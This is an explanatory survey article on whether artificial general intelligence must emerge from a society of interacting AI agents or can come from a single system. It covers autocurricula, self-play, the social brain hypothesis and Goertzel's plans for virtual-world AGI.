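# Is a society of AGIs needed to build AGI? The collective and single-system routes to human-level AI

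## What is being asked, and what counts as a society of AGIs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about how AGI could arise. On the single-system route, developers build one model or agent that is general by itself. On the collective route, general ability emerges as many AI systems interact, which may involve competing, trading, teaching one another or dividing up work. Some researchers think only the collective route can succeed. Others see a population of AIs as a useful training ground, or as something that will matter only once AGI exists. Researchers use the same few words for these different positions, and much of the disagreement depends on what those words mean.

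### AGI, agents and societies

Even definitions of AGI vary. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets the threshold at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, requires a system that can do any task people routinely do. A model with a few persistent gaps in its abilities would meet the first definition but not the second. A network whose members cover for one another's gaps therefore has a greater advantage under the stricter definition.

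Both definitions compare AI with an individual person. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) object that human intelligence is already a collective property, so nobody quite knows what "human scale" means. Genewein and colleagues partly agree, because human performance changes as textbooks and better tools make people more capable. They therefore use today's individuals as the standard. For artificial superintelligence (ASI), their next stage up, they compare the machine with large groups of experts instead, partly to avoid defining where an individual ends and a collective begins.

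An agent is a program that observes, decides and acts towards goals over many steps. A multi-agent system is any set of interacting agents, from narrow programs bidding in an auction to one language model running under three sets of instructions as planner, coder and reviewer. A society of AGIs is a multi-agent system in which many AI agents, each general or becoming so, interact over a long time and influence one another.

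*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) proposes four conditions for a valid agent society. One is that members have individualised objectives, meaning that each pursues its own interest (or its user's) even where that conflicts with the interests of other members or of the system as a whole. These objectives can be alike, so traders who all want profit can form a society. A planner, an executor and a reviewer that write software together cannot, because they have no purpose apart from the code. Another condition is that members are subject to shared rules and governance, which determine what they may do, what they can see and what happens when they break a rule. Agents that act for their users on the open internet and deal with each other through ad hoc channels don't meet this condition, however often they interact.

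Autonomy requires the agents to make most of the decisions themselves. Trading algorithms on a stock exchange are numerous, follow strict rules and have goals specific to their firms, but they carry out strategies that people wrote in advance, so Lee and colleagues regard the exchange as a society of firms, not of programs. Finally, scale and complexity require a large population that interacts over a sustained period and produces collective patterns that nobody could infer from the individuals alone. Two or three agents haggling over a price don't meet this condition, and neither do commercial chatbots, which serve billions of users but don't influence one another over time.

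By this standard, Lee and colleagues judge that no valid AI agent society exists yet. They say Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has real scale, but its public posts don't show how far the agents act on their own initiative or whether they have stable goals. AgentSociety, a 2025 simulation, had 10,000 agents, but its designers fixed the rules and gave the agents cooperative aims.

Lee and colleagues leave open how many agents make a large population and how to measure autonomy, and they do not claim that their list of conditions is complete. They also do not require general ability, so a crowd of narrow shopping agents could qualify as a society. In a society of AGIs, the members must also be general or on the way there. The condition about objectives has the greatest consequences, because it rules out any team of agents that exists only to finish a common task. Genewein and colleagues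 sketch a future in which huge numbers of near-identical AIs continuously share what they know and cooperate to an extreme degree. Under this condition, those AIs would be a collective, perhaps a very capable one, but not a society.

### Four claims that sound alike

The claim that AGI needs a society can mean any of four things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

The training claim is that no AI system can become general without interacting with other AI agents during training, so one AGI trained without such interaction would refute it. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, illustrate the reasoning behind the claim with a board game. A lone player who places black stones on a grid to enclose as much territory as possible soon finds the best solution, which is to line the edge, and then has nothing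 left to learn. Adding an opponent with white stones turns the exercise into Go, which gives the player much more to learn.

That test depends on what counts as a society. Language models learn from text written by a society of humans, so a defender of the claim could reply that the system did develop in a society. But the claim helps us choose between the two routes only if the society has to consist of AIs. Some training methods also set a model against copies of itself, or have one model grade another's answers. A few copies in a training run are a multi-agent system, but they meet few of Lee and colleagues' conditions, and counting them as a society would make the claim very hard to refute.

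The composition claim is that the first AGI will be a network of agents, however it is developed. Tomašev and colleagues call this patchwork AGI, meaning general ability that belongs to a network of narrower agents and to none of them alone. They claim only that AGI *may* first appear in this form, which almost no evidence could refute. Evans and colleagues go further and write that the familiar picture of a single mind raising itself to godlike intelligence is "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". The composition claim would be refuted if a single agent reached AGI by itself before any network of lesser agents did. Tomašev and colleagues say it would be supported by a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough domains to count as general.

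The training claim can be true without the composition claim, and vice versa. A population might train an individual that afterwards works well alone, and a network might consist of models that their makers trained in isolation.

A more modest position, the efficiency claim, is that a society would reach AGI sooner or for less money than a single system. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) fits this position as worded. It reviews several social mechanisms, including arms races and learning by imitation, finds that each has brought only partial success in AI, and posits that a system combining them all is "more likely to succeed". *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired approaches, likewise calls communities of agents a "compelling approach to AGI", which does not imply that they are necessary. Tomašev and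 colleagues argue from cost that a frontier model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses settle for cheaper ones that are good enough, and this demand fills the market with specialists.

A matched-budget comparison would count against the efficiency claim if a single agent did as well as or better than a group given the same total tokens, computation or money. One such result on one kind of task would settle little, but the same result across a broad range of tasks would be hard to explain away. Reaching AGI with a single system would not be enough to refute the claim, since a society might have got there faster.

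The last claim, the sequel claim, is that societies of AIs matter only after AGI exists. Genewein and colleagues list large multi-agent collectives as one of four pathways from AGI to ASI, along with further scaling, new AI paradigms and recursive self-improvement. They do not say that collectives contribute nothing before AGI, so the sequel claim is stronger than theirs. It is still a natural position for anyone who expects the first AGI to be one laboratory's model. A population of agents below human level that became general, individually or as a network, would refute it.

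### Why "necessary" is so much stronger than "helpful"

Computer Go shows that something can help without being necessary. DeepMind's program AlphaGo first learned from records of games between strong human players. The records helped, and in 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. A year later its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play, used no human games, and beat the earlier program. Leibo and colleagues recount that it rediscovered several standard sequences known from human play and later dropped some of them for better ones. This one success was enough to show that human games weren't necessary, though no number of successes with human games could have proved that they were.

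Likewise, many experiments in which groups of agents learn faster than agents learning alone would support the efficiency claim but barely strengthen the training claim. Showing that a society is necessary requires an argument that rules out every other route, including routes nobody has tried.

A society might be necessary for AGI without being enough to produce it. Leibo and colleagues point out that agents in a game like rock-paper-scissors can cycle through the same strategies forever, each adapting to the other without learning anything new.

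*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) makes a claim of necessity that is precise enough to test, although the claim concerns an added layer that checks and governs a model's work, not a society of AGIs. On CausalT5k, a test of causal reasoning, frontier models reach at least 96% on a safety score when the questions concern what one observes, but only 20 to 75% when they concern what would have happened otherwise. The paper predicts that no model will bring this gap within 10 points through scaling or reasoning training alone, and a model that did so would falsify the claim. Evans and colleagues name no comparable result that would count against their claim.

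### The circularity problem

If the members of a society of AGIs must themselves be AGIs, then somebody has to build an AGI before the society can exist, so a society can't be how the first AGI arose. Taken at face value, this objection defeats both the training claim and the composition claim, and leaves the sequel claim as the only sensible claim about societies.

The usual answer is that the members need not be general at the start. Agents below human level could become general together in two ways.

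In one, each agent improves because the others do. A beginner that trains against a grandmaster loses every game and gets no signal about which moves were good. Against another beginner it wins about half the time, and each improvement by one player makes the problem slightly harder for the other. Leibo and colleagues call this self-generated sequence of challenges an autocurriculum. The process doesn't require a participant much more capable than the rest. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the same point in an email reproduced in *An observation on self play*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that agents in a shared environment face the right level of challenge "no matter how smart (or not smart) they are".

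In the other, the patchwork case, the agents stay narrow, but the network becomes general because each task reaches an agent that can do it. This avoids the circularity, since no individual AGI has to exist at any stage.

In the first version, an agent taken from the final population and examined alone is an AGI, while in the second it is still a specialist. Evidence that agents improve one another by competing is therefore relevant to the training claim but has little bearing on whether a network of specialists can be general.

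The answer meets the charge of circularity because it describes a sequence of steps, none of which presupposes AGI. But it does not establish that the sequence reaches AGI. The best-known successes of self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or past versions of itself, come from games with fixed rules and a clear winner. The rock-paper-scissors case shows that agents can keep adapting to each other indefinitely without becoming more capable. How far self-play can keep improving agents outside games is an empirical question.

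### Minsky's society of mind

The idea of getting general intelligence from parts that lack it is older than any of these papers. Marvin Minsky, who helped found AI research at MIT, proposed in the *Prologue* to his 1986 book *The Society of Mind* that one can build a mind from many little parts, "each mindless by itself". He called the parts agents, which has caused confusion ever since because the term resembles present-day vocabulary.

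In *Examining the Society of Mind*, Singh (2003) traces the theory to a robot that Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students built in the late 1960s. The robot used cameras and a mechanical hand to copy structures made of children's building blocks. No single method worked well enough, so the team ended up writing hundreds of little programs with names like Move, See and Grasp. Minsky and Papert came to think that only a society of different processes would work. This went against the conventional view at the time, expressed by Allen Newell in 1962, that a problem solver should be "a single personality, wandering over a goal net".

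An agent in this theory is about the size of a subroutine. Minsky and Papert thought most agents were too simple to understand one another's languages, and in the theory mental activity consists of agents switching each other on and off. Singh warns against taking the metaphor too literally, because people in a community are general-purpose and Minsky's agents are specialised. A member of a society of AGIs could still plan a journey or learn a trade on its own, whereas Grasp, an agent in the block-building robot, would only be a routine for closing a hand.

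Minsky was thus describing the inside of one mind. A developer on the single-system route can accept the whole theory and build a single AGI with a society of mind inside it, so the theory does not support the view that AGI requires many whole minds. A similar point applies to what Evans and colleagues call a society of thought, the debate-like exchanges between perspectives in a single model's written reasoning. The perspectives are far from mindless, but they are passages in one model's reasoning, and no separate agent produces any of them.

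### Chronology

- Early 1970s: Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, first discussions of the society of mind
- 1986: Minsky, *The Society of Mind*
- 2000: Marcus Hutter, AIXI (a theoretical single agent)
- 2007: Ben Goertzel, plans for AI in online virtual worlds
- 2018: Ilya Sutskever, lectures on self-play
- 2019: Leibo and colleagues, autocurricula; Eric Drexler, Comprehensive AI Services (many bounded services in place of one agent)
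- 2024: Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, the social path
- 2025: Tomašev and colleagues, patchwork AGI
- 2026: Evans and colleagues, the plural intelligence explosion; Genewein and colleagues, pathways from AGI to ASI; Lee and colleagues, conditions for an agent society

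## The view that general intelligence can only grow among other agents

The training claim, that no AI system can become general without learning among other AI agents, depends on a four-step argument about where a learner's problems come from.

1. A learner improves only while it meets problems that are new to it and neither trivial nor hopeless.
2. A fixed environment or dataset sooner or later has no more such problems to offer.
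3. Other learners keep supplying them, because whenever one learner adapts, the rest face a changed situation.
4. Open-ended growth in intelligence therefore requires other learners.

These steps draw mostly on work by Leibo and colleagues and by Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, but neither group goes as far as step 4. Leibo and colleagues conclude only that copying individual abilities such as attention, memory and planning is "likely incomplete" as a research programme.

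### Why a fixed world runs out

Leibo and colleagues start from a definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt to a wide range of complex environments. By this definition, an agent can become only as intelligent as its environments require, so researchers who want more intelligent agents have to keep building environments. In the 2010s, researchers built simulated 3D worlds where agents found their way through mazes, foraged on rough ground and took tests borrowed from psychology. Each new world takes about as much work as designing a video game, a bottleneck that Leibo and colleagues call the "problem problem".

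Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue that a language model can learn only the relationships contained in its training text. That text is enormous and nobody has to design it, but it is fixed. Their example is the double-slit experiment, in which light passing through two narrow slits forms a pattern of bands. They argue that an algorithm trained on everything people knew before the experiment could not have predicted the result. To get past such limits, an algorithm has to generate its own data.

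In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, sees what happens and repeats whatever earned a reward. This generates its own data, and in a simulation it can do so forever. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe two ways it still stalls. In a small, unchanging world, the agent settles on the actions that earn rewards and repeats them in the same situations, so its experience contains nothing new. In a very large world, the rewarded behaviour may be so elaborate that the agent almost never produces it by accident, so it gets no signal to learn from. Language models that train on their own output have a related problem, because the rarer kinds of text drop out and later rounds have less to learn from.

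The double-slit example supports the need for a society less than it seems to, because the algorithm lacked an experiment, which a physicist working alone could have carried out. Nature and mathematics are full of unsolved problems, but most are far too hard for a solitary learner, and nobody has put them in order. Step 2 is therefore more plausible as a claim about problems of the right difficulty than about problems in general.

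Designers can adjust the difficulty without adding other agents. They can make the environment adapt to the agent, reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, or have it set its own goals. In *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*, a 2018 talk at MIT, Sutskever described a method called hindsight experience replay. If a robot arm tries to push a puck to point A and the puck ends up at point B, the algorithm uses the attempt as an example of how to reach B. The robot therefore learns something from every attempt, however bad it is at the start.

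Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues raise two objections to these methods. Computation that an agent uses to look for new goals is not available for getting better at old ones, and even if a designer avoids that trade-off, someone still has to decide in which direction the agent should explore. Both objections are reasonable, but they support only the efficiency claim, that a society would reach AGI sooner or with fewer resources. They don't settle whether a lone learner could reach it at all.

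### How other learners supply problems

Leibo and colleagues use the term "autocurriculum" for the sequence of challenges that agents create for one another by adapting. The idea depends on a distinction between choosing a strategy and learning to carry it out. A forager that decides to defend a patch of berries still has to learn the movements involved. Learning to carry out a strategy can make up most of the learning in a physical or simulated world, though it is easy in most board games, where a player only has to place or move a piece.

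Suppose two agents can each follow strategy A or strategy B. While the first agent follows A, the second earns the same payoff whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn. If the first agent switches to B, the second agent's payoff depends on which strategy it follows, and it has to learn to carry out the better one. That may change the first agent's best strategy, in which case the first agent must learn something new too. Leibo and colleagues call each such change a challenge, and a long chain of them can lead agents to skills that neither would have found by trial and error in an unchanging environment.

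This also changes how agents explore. Normally, a reinforcement learner has to give up some reward now to try things that might bring more reward later. Among other learners, it can keep doing what currently seems best and still meet unfamiliar situations, because the others keep changing its environment. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". They think life on Earth solved the exploration problem this way. Early photosynthesising organisms, for instance, released most of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and many later species evolved to depend on it.

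Cooperation produces challenges too. When many people share a fishery, each gains by catching a little more, but together they ruin it. No individual can prevent this by holding back, so the group needs a rule and someone to enforce it. But everyone would rather leave the enforcing to somebody else, which creates a second social dilemma. If the group appoints enforcers, it then has to monitor them. Leibo and colleagues suggest that solving one social dilemma always creates another, so a society faces a series of problems that grow in scope and complexity. They cite simulations in which some agents learned to punish those who took too much from a common resource. This is evidence for the first step in the series. Their open questions include whether the series continues and how the idea could be formalised or refuted.

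Step 3 requires new problems, but a changed situation can just as easily bring back an old one, as in the rock-paper-scissors cycles. Leibo and colleagues ask whether autocurricula will produce enough variety to solve the problem problem, and answer "Perhaps not." They also note that nothing in the account so far is specific to humans, since every animal lives among competitors but only humans have reached the moon. They attribute the difference to humans' exceptionally long cultural memory, which keeps a population from repeating old cycles and lets one innovation build on another. Even on their account, then, interaction produces open-ended growth only if the population also keeps what it learns.

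### Five mechanisms and their limits

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues divide the influence of other agents into several mechanisms. They hope these mechanisms will produce what they call compounding innovation, meaning innovation that keeps creating the conditions for more innovation. They also report where each mechanism tends to stop.

Population pressure is the simplest mechanism. When a population grows and its food supply doesn't, the best-known source becomes crowded, and individuals who find a neglected one do better. An algorithm called Malthusian reinforcement learning copies this by letting the number of agents of each kind rise and fall with the rewards they earn. A successful strategy attracts so many agents that it is no longer rewarding, and they have to look for another. According to Leibo and colleagues, this helps agents escape mediocre solutions where the best single-agent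 methods get stuck. But agents explore only as far as competition pushes them, and they often fail to find arrangements that require cooperation.

In an arms race, each side's improvement forces the other to improve. Cheetahs catch the slower gazelles, so gazelles become faster, and then the slower cheetahs starve. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues cite evidence that an arms race alone does not sustain improvement. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the range of sensible strategies shrinks as the players get better, until only a few remain that beat one another in a cycle. They conclude that compounding innovation seems possible only outside such games. This is a serious qualification because many of the best-known successes of self-play came from two-player contests of this kind.

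Machiavellian selection requires that agents recognise one another and interact repeatedly. They then benefit from returning favours, and therefore also from cheating while appearing to return them, spotting cheats, and avoiding being spotted. Individuals who understand others better can predict and manipulate them, and are harder to predict themselves, so the level of understanding needed to compete keeps rising. In principle this could continue without end, but in animals the size and energy needs of the brain set a limit. In any population, the mechanism can also leave everyone stuck in a bad collective arrangement that no individual can change.

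In social learning, an agent gets a skill by copying someone who has it, which avoids the long search the first inventor went through. Reinforcement learning agents will do this without special instruction, for example by following a better-informed agent through a maze. However, copying takes less effort than inventing, so imitators can displace inventors, which leaves less worth copying. More fundamentally, an agent can copy only behaviour that somebody already shows, so social learning spreads innovations without producing them.

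Cumulative culture is knowledge that grows over generations because learners keep and improve what others found. It requires accurate transmission, which in humans depends on teaching and language. Leibo and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a larger population puts more pressure on its members to innovate, and useful innovations spread and support a still larger population. A larger population is also less likely to lose a craft through bad luck, such as the death of the only master who knew it. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues add that language removed a limit on the Machiavellian arms race. More knowledge had required a bigger brain until language let a group spread its knowledge across many people and pass it on through speech.

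Population pressure, arms races and Machiavellian selection produce new behaviour but tend to end in a cycle or a standstill, and social learning preserves behaviour without creating it. Cumulative culture does both, and human history makes it the only one of the five mechanisms with a clear case of growth continuing over many generations. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues wrote that the multi-agent algorithms of the time "still fail at compounding innovation". They saw a possible beginning of such compounding on the internet, where people and language models now produce text that both learn from, but warned that models retrained on their own output may deteriorate.

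### What step 4 leaves open

AGI might not require other learners even if they are the only source of endless problems, because AGI is a finite level of ability, set by what individual people can do. A dataset or a set of designed environments might run out of useful problems only above that level, in which case a single system would reach AGI and then stall. Step 4 would then support the sequel claim, that societies matter only after AGI exists. To support the training claim, its defenders would have to show that the supply runs out below the human level, and neither paper attempts this. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues grant that large models trained on fixed data already match people on a wide variety of tasks, and they present data generation as the way to the next level.

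The other learners also need not be AIs. A single AI that works among people meets others who adapt to it, such as customers who change their minds and competitors who copy its methods. A population of AIs could supply challenges much faster, because people adapt slowly and an AI can run only a limited number of trials on them. But this again suggests only that a society of AIs would help, not that it is necessary.

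### Sutskever's two conditions

Sutskever gave a bolder version of the argument in his 2018 talk. He asked what task one should set for a system that is meant to become truly intelligent. Self-play appealed to him because each agent is part of the other's environment, so the agents set the task for each other. He also saw a practical advantage in self-play because it turns computation into data, and he expected computation to become cheap.

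He then noted that the human brain has grown quickly over the past two million years. His theory was that our ancestors' survival had come to depend more on their standing in the tribe than on lions and tigers. A slightly larger brain is a great help when the main difficulty in life is other creatures with large brains. He also mentioned that social apes and social birds behave alike in various ways despite having very different brain structures, which suggests that social life pushed both in the same direction. He thought that research on self-play, if it succeeded, should end in a society of agents with language, negotiation, trade, politics and a justice system.

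From this he made a conditional prediction, which he introduced as a "speculative digression". If one believes that such a society is a plausible place for fully general intelligence to emerge, and if the experience with OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota 2 carries over once the details are right, then the competence of agents in the society should increase very rapidly. In the one-against-one version of the game, the bot had gone from random play to the level of the world champion in perhaps five months.

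Sutskever's conclusion is about speed. In his first condition, he assumes only that general intelligence could plausibly emerge in a society of agents, so someone could accept everything he said and still expect a single system to get there first. Answering an audience question, he said that simply training larger and deeper language models would "go surprisingly far".

The second condition is riskier. Dota 2 has fixed rules and a clear winner, whereas a society with politics and a justice system has neither. In the same talk, Sutskever described the difficulty that agents in self-play become good at whatever helps them against each other. He said the biggest open question is how to get agents that can then do a range of tasks that people specify and find useful.

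Sutskever returned to the subject in a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. By then he had left OpenAI and was running his own company, Safe Superintelligence. Patel asked why nobody had publicly shown self-play working with language models. Sutskever replied that self-play had been appealing because it promised a way to make models from computation alone, without data, which matters a great deal if data is the bottleneck. But he called its older form, in which agents compete against each other, "too narrow". He said it develops skills such as negotiation, handling conflict and strategy, and is useful to people who want those skills.

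That list closely resembles what Machiavellian selection should produce. If competition between agents mainly makes them better at competing with agents, then social life can lead to general intelligence only if social skill also becomes useful for things like physics or cooking. This evidently happened in humans, whatever first enlarged their brains. Sutskever's later remarks suggest that he no longer counts on the older kind of self-play to make it happen in AI agents.

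Sutskever had not given up on multi-agent training altogether. He said that self-play continues in other forms, such as debate between models, or set-ups in which one model writes a proof or an answer and another has an incentive to find mistakes in it. He thinks language models from different companies resemble one another because they learn from much the same text in the first stage of training. Competition could make them more varied, since agents that work on one problem and can see each other's approaches have a reason to try something different. When Patel asked what one would gain from a million copies of Sutskever, he expected diminishing returns because the copies would be too alike.

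In the interview, he was most concerned that models generalise far worse than people do. He said that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes that models make. He described research at his company on understanding generalisation. Poor generalisation is a different diagnosis from the one in the data-generation argument. If a learner draws too little from each problem, more problems will help but won't correct how little it learns from each one.

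### Karpathy on models without culture

Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in an October 2025 interview that nobody had yet made two powerful multi-agent ideas work for language models. One was culture, meaning a growing body of knowledge that models write for their own purposes. No model writes a book that other models read and learn from. The other was self-play, in which, for example, one model invents harder and harder problems for another to solve.

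This fits the argument of Leibo and colleagues quite well, since they think culture is what turns a cycle of challenges into progress. But Karpathy attributed the absence of culture to the models' immaturity. He compared them to gifted children with perfect memories, who can pass doctoral exams but still think like primary school pupils, and he doubted that such children could create a culture. On this view, individual models have to mature before a society of them can accumulate anything, whereas the training claim requires that living in a society makes them mature.

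The two can be reconciled if individuals and culture improve together in small steps, as they presumably did in human evolution. A population of mediocre models might write mediocre notes, from which slightly better models learn to write better ones. Whether these improvements accumulate depends on how much each generation adds compared with what it garbles or loses. The losses can be larger, as when models deteriorate from training on their own output. But that happens when nobody selects which output is worth keeping, whereas human cultures discard a great deal.

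### Did social life enlarge the brain?

Much of the argument's appeal comes from biology. Sutskever's theory about standing in the tribe is a version of the social brain hypothesis, which the anthropologist Robin Dunbar developed in the 1990s. Dunbar found that primate species living in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. The neocortex is the outer part of the brain and is involved in planning and reasoning. He reasoned that a primate has to track its relationships with the other members of its group, and their relationships with one another, so the size of the neocortex limits how large a group can hold together. Extending the trend to humans gives a group of about 150.

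Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham tested the idea on a much larger sample of more than 140 primate species in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017). They accounted for body size and for similarities between closely related species. Diet predicted brain size better than the measures of social life they tested, which included group size and mating system. Primates that eat fruit had about 25% more brain tissue than leaf-eaters of the same body weight, and the social measures added little to the prediction.

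There are at least two ways to explain the result. One is that fruit is scattered and seasonal, so fruit-eaters have to remember where and when to look, whereas leaves are everywhere. The hard problems would then come from the physical environment, contrary to the social argument. The other is that fruit contains more usable energy, which may let fruit-eaters sustain a large brain. That would leave open which problems the brain evolved to solve. A defender of Dunbar's hypothesis can also object that it concerns the neocortex, while the study measured the whole brain, and that group size is a poor measure of how complicated the animals' relationships are.

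In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (2018), Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner used a mathematical model to study what caused the brain to grow in the human lineage, which comparisons between living species cannot show. Individuals in the model divide their energy between the brain, reproduction and the rest of the body. A brain takes a lot of energy to grow and run, but it provides skills for obtaining more. The researchers varied the mix of challenges in which individuals used these skills: one individual against nature, several cooperating against nature, one individual against another, and one group against another. They then looked for the mix that produced adults with brains and bodies of human size.

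The model best reproduced the human outcome with 60% ecological challenges faced alone, 30% cooperative challenges and 10% competition between groups. Competition between individuals, which is central to the Machiavellian account and Sutskever's theory, appeared unimportant. Cooperation tended to make brains smaller, because individuals could rely on their partners' skills and save energy. These percentages are model settings, not measurements of how our ancestors spent their time, and a model with different assumptions about energy use or skills could give a different mix.

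In González-Forero and Gardner's model, hard ecological problems lead to a large brain only if already skilled individuals continue to benefit from learning more. González-Forero and Gardner suggested that culture may have made this possible. Someone who has to discover everything alone soon reaches the point where more learning is hardly worth the effort, but good teachers delay that point considerably. The study is therefore evidence against the arms-race version of the biological premise, but is compatible with the cultural version.

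Social life can also make individuals less intelligent. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues discuss major evolutionary transitions, in which individuals become parts of a larger unit, as when single cells formed the first animals and insects formed colonies. Clever parts are useful to the larger unit but hard to control, and they tend to become simpler. Ants and other colony insects have specialised castes with reduced brains. Among social mammals, too, brains and neocortex are smaller in groups that contain more close relatives and divide their labour more. Human societies have so far avoided this because people move between many overlapping groups and no group controls them completely.

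This is awkward for the training claim, which says that a society should produce individuals who are general, because each member may need to be less general the more tightly the population cooperates. It is much less awkward for the composition claim, which says that the first AGI will be a network, since an ant colony can do things that no single ant can.

### Does evolution's route bind engineers?

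Even if the social brain hypothesis were entirely correct, it would explain only how one lineage became intelligent. That would be good evidence that social life can contribute to general intelligence under some conditions, but it wouldn't rule out routes that evolution never took.

Engineers probably have other routes to general intelligence. In evolution, nobody set problems for a species at a suitable level, so the problems had to come from the physical world or from other organisms. An engineer can write problems, grade the answers and restart the learner from an earlier point if it gets stuck. The engineer can also begin with what human societies have already worked out and written down, and so use the product of cultural evolution without repeating the process.

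Still, engineers face a version of the same difficulty. As Leibo and colleagues argued, they can write only so many problems by hand, and at some point they will want an automatic supply that keeps pace with the learner. One solution is a second program that generates tasks and makes them harder as the learner improves. The two programs then adapt to each other, which is the essential feature of an autocurriculum. But they are hardly a society, because the generator need not have interests of its own or do anything except generate tasks, and a single company could run both programs as parts of one training process.

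On this reading, step 3 doesn't establish enough to support step 4. The learner keeps facing new problems because something adapts to it, but that something doesn't have to be another general agent. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues seem to accept this. They suggest that some parts, such as curiosity or a module for social learning, could be engineered, and they recommend neither programming everything in nor leaving everything to emerge from interaction. They want flexibility mainly in how agents' incentives come to fit together and in how culture builds up.

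A defender of the training claim could instead make a conceptual argument, which would limit what engineers can build in a way that history does not. Leibo and colleagues come close to making one. They credit groups with symphonies, moon landings and agriculture that feeds billions, and argue that the truly intelligent units are communities and civilisations, which consist of people somewhat as people consist of cells. If general intelligence belongs only to communities, then an isolated AI can't have it, however capable it is.

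But then no isolated person has general intelligence either, and the usual definitions of AGI take an individual person as the standard. A single system could meet that standard long before any system, single or collective, matched a civilisation.

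## Plans to raise societies of AGIs in online virtual worlds

Agents need a shared environment to learn from one another, and simulated worlds take a lot of work to build. In 2007 Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who ran a small company called Novamente, proposed using worlds that other people had already built. The best known was Second Life, where users moved around as animated figures called avatars and could build, trade or chat largely as they pleased. UgoTrade's *Artificial General Intelligence in Second Life* (2007) reported that Goertzel presented such worlds as the golden path to AGI at that year's Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI.

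### Cheap bodies and many teachers

Researchers had long disagreed about whether an AI needs a body. Most early AI programs barely had one, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks and others argued that intelligence has to develop through dealing with the physical world. But robots were expensive, and developers spent much of their time on sensors and motors. IEET's *Nine Years to a Positive Singularity* (2008), a summary of one of Goertzel's talks, gives these problems as a reason to prefer virtual worlds. Adding an avatar costs almost nothing, and researchers in different countries can work in the same world.

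Virtual worlds also offered more teachers, since thousands of users could talk to a pet in Second Life for fun, while a robot in a laboratory meets only a few graduate students. Goertzel expected some of these users to pay. He told UgoTrade that owners might buy knowledge for their agents or send a virtual baby to a school that charged tuition, and that companies might hire agents as employees.

Goertzel's other reason was that he thought shared situations in a virtual world would give words their meaning. A program that learns only from text can discover that "ball" often appears near "throw", but it has never seen anyone throw a ball. In a virtual world, the program and the user can see the same objects. If the user asks for the red ball and the program brings the blue one, the user can correct it, and the program can connect the words with what it sees.

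He didn't think any of this was indispensable. He called embodiment very useful but probably not strictly necessary, so his plan is a version of the efficiency claim.

### Goertzel's parrots

Goertzel wanted to start with virtual pets, then move on to talking parrots and eventually babies. The parrots are the most interesting part of the plan because each would have memories of its own owner and experiences, while all of them would draw on a common knowledge base, including what they knew of English. When a parrot said something apt, its user would reward it, and the software would become more likely to make similar remarks. A phrase that one parrot learned from one user could therefore improve the speech of all the others. Better parrots would attract more users, who would teach them more.

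This is very different from the training claim, because the parrots learn mainly from people. They interact with each other mostly through the shared knowledge base, so one could as easily describe them as a single learner with many bodies. Goertzel also told UgoTrade that about three quarters of the system's processing could run on users' own computers, while the rest had to stay on central servers.

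At times he imagined something closer to a society, in which baby AIs, partial copies of human minds and avatars controlled by people would all learn from each other in a huge simulated world. But he had little hope of evolving intelligence from scratch in the virtual worlds of the time. He thought earlier artificial life experiments had stalled because their simulated physics, chemistry and biology were too poor, and that Second Life simulated these no better. Its advantage was that people there could teach a learning program human knowledge just by playing with it.

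Companies that run chatbots now do something similar to the parrot scheme. They collect users' judgements of the answers and use them to adjust a model that serves everyone. Unlike the parrots, language models learned most of their English from text before this adjustment, without a body, so Goertzel was right to hedge about embodiment.

### What Novamente and OpenCog built

Novamente called its software a Cognition Engine. In September 2007, Mark Ward of BBC News described programs that learned by controlling avatars, at first pets. Geoff Duncan of Digital Trends added that the pets would find their own paths, use statistics to make inferences and perhaps learn from one another. According to HowStuffWorks, Goertzel said the company already had a "fully functioning animal brain" and expected virtual dogs and monkeys to go on sale that October.

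The release date slipped, and in March 2008 The Kurzweil Library's *Virtual pets can learn just like babies* reported a demonstration of one virtual pet, with a release planned for later that year. Goertzel's group also started OpenCog, an open-source toolkit for AGI researchers. *OpenCog*, an introduction to the project, describes its first experiments, some of which controlled characters in virtual worlds while others worked on understanding language outside them. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Goertzel spent quite a while discussing the ambiguity of natural language, using a scene in Second Life. A sceptical reporter for The New Atlantis was surprised to hear a problem this basic discussed at such an ambitious event.

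Researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute also worked in Second Life, as Novamente did. *Bringing Second Life To Life* (2008) describes their character, which could reason about what others believe, including false beliefs, an ability psychologists test in young children. The Rensselaer researchers engineered this ability, whereas Goertzel hoped his agents would acquire such abilities by being taught.

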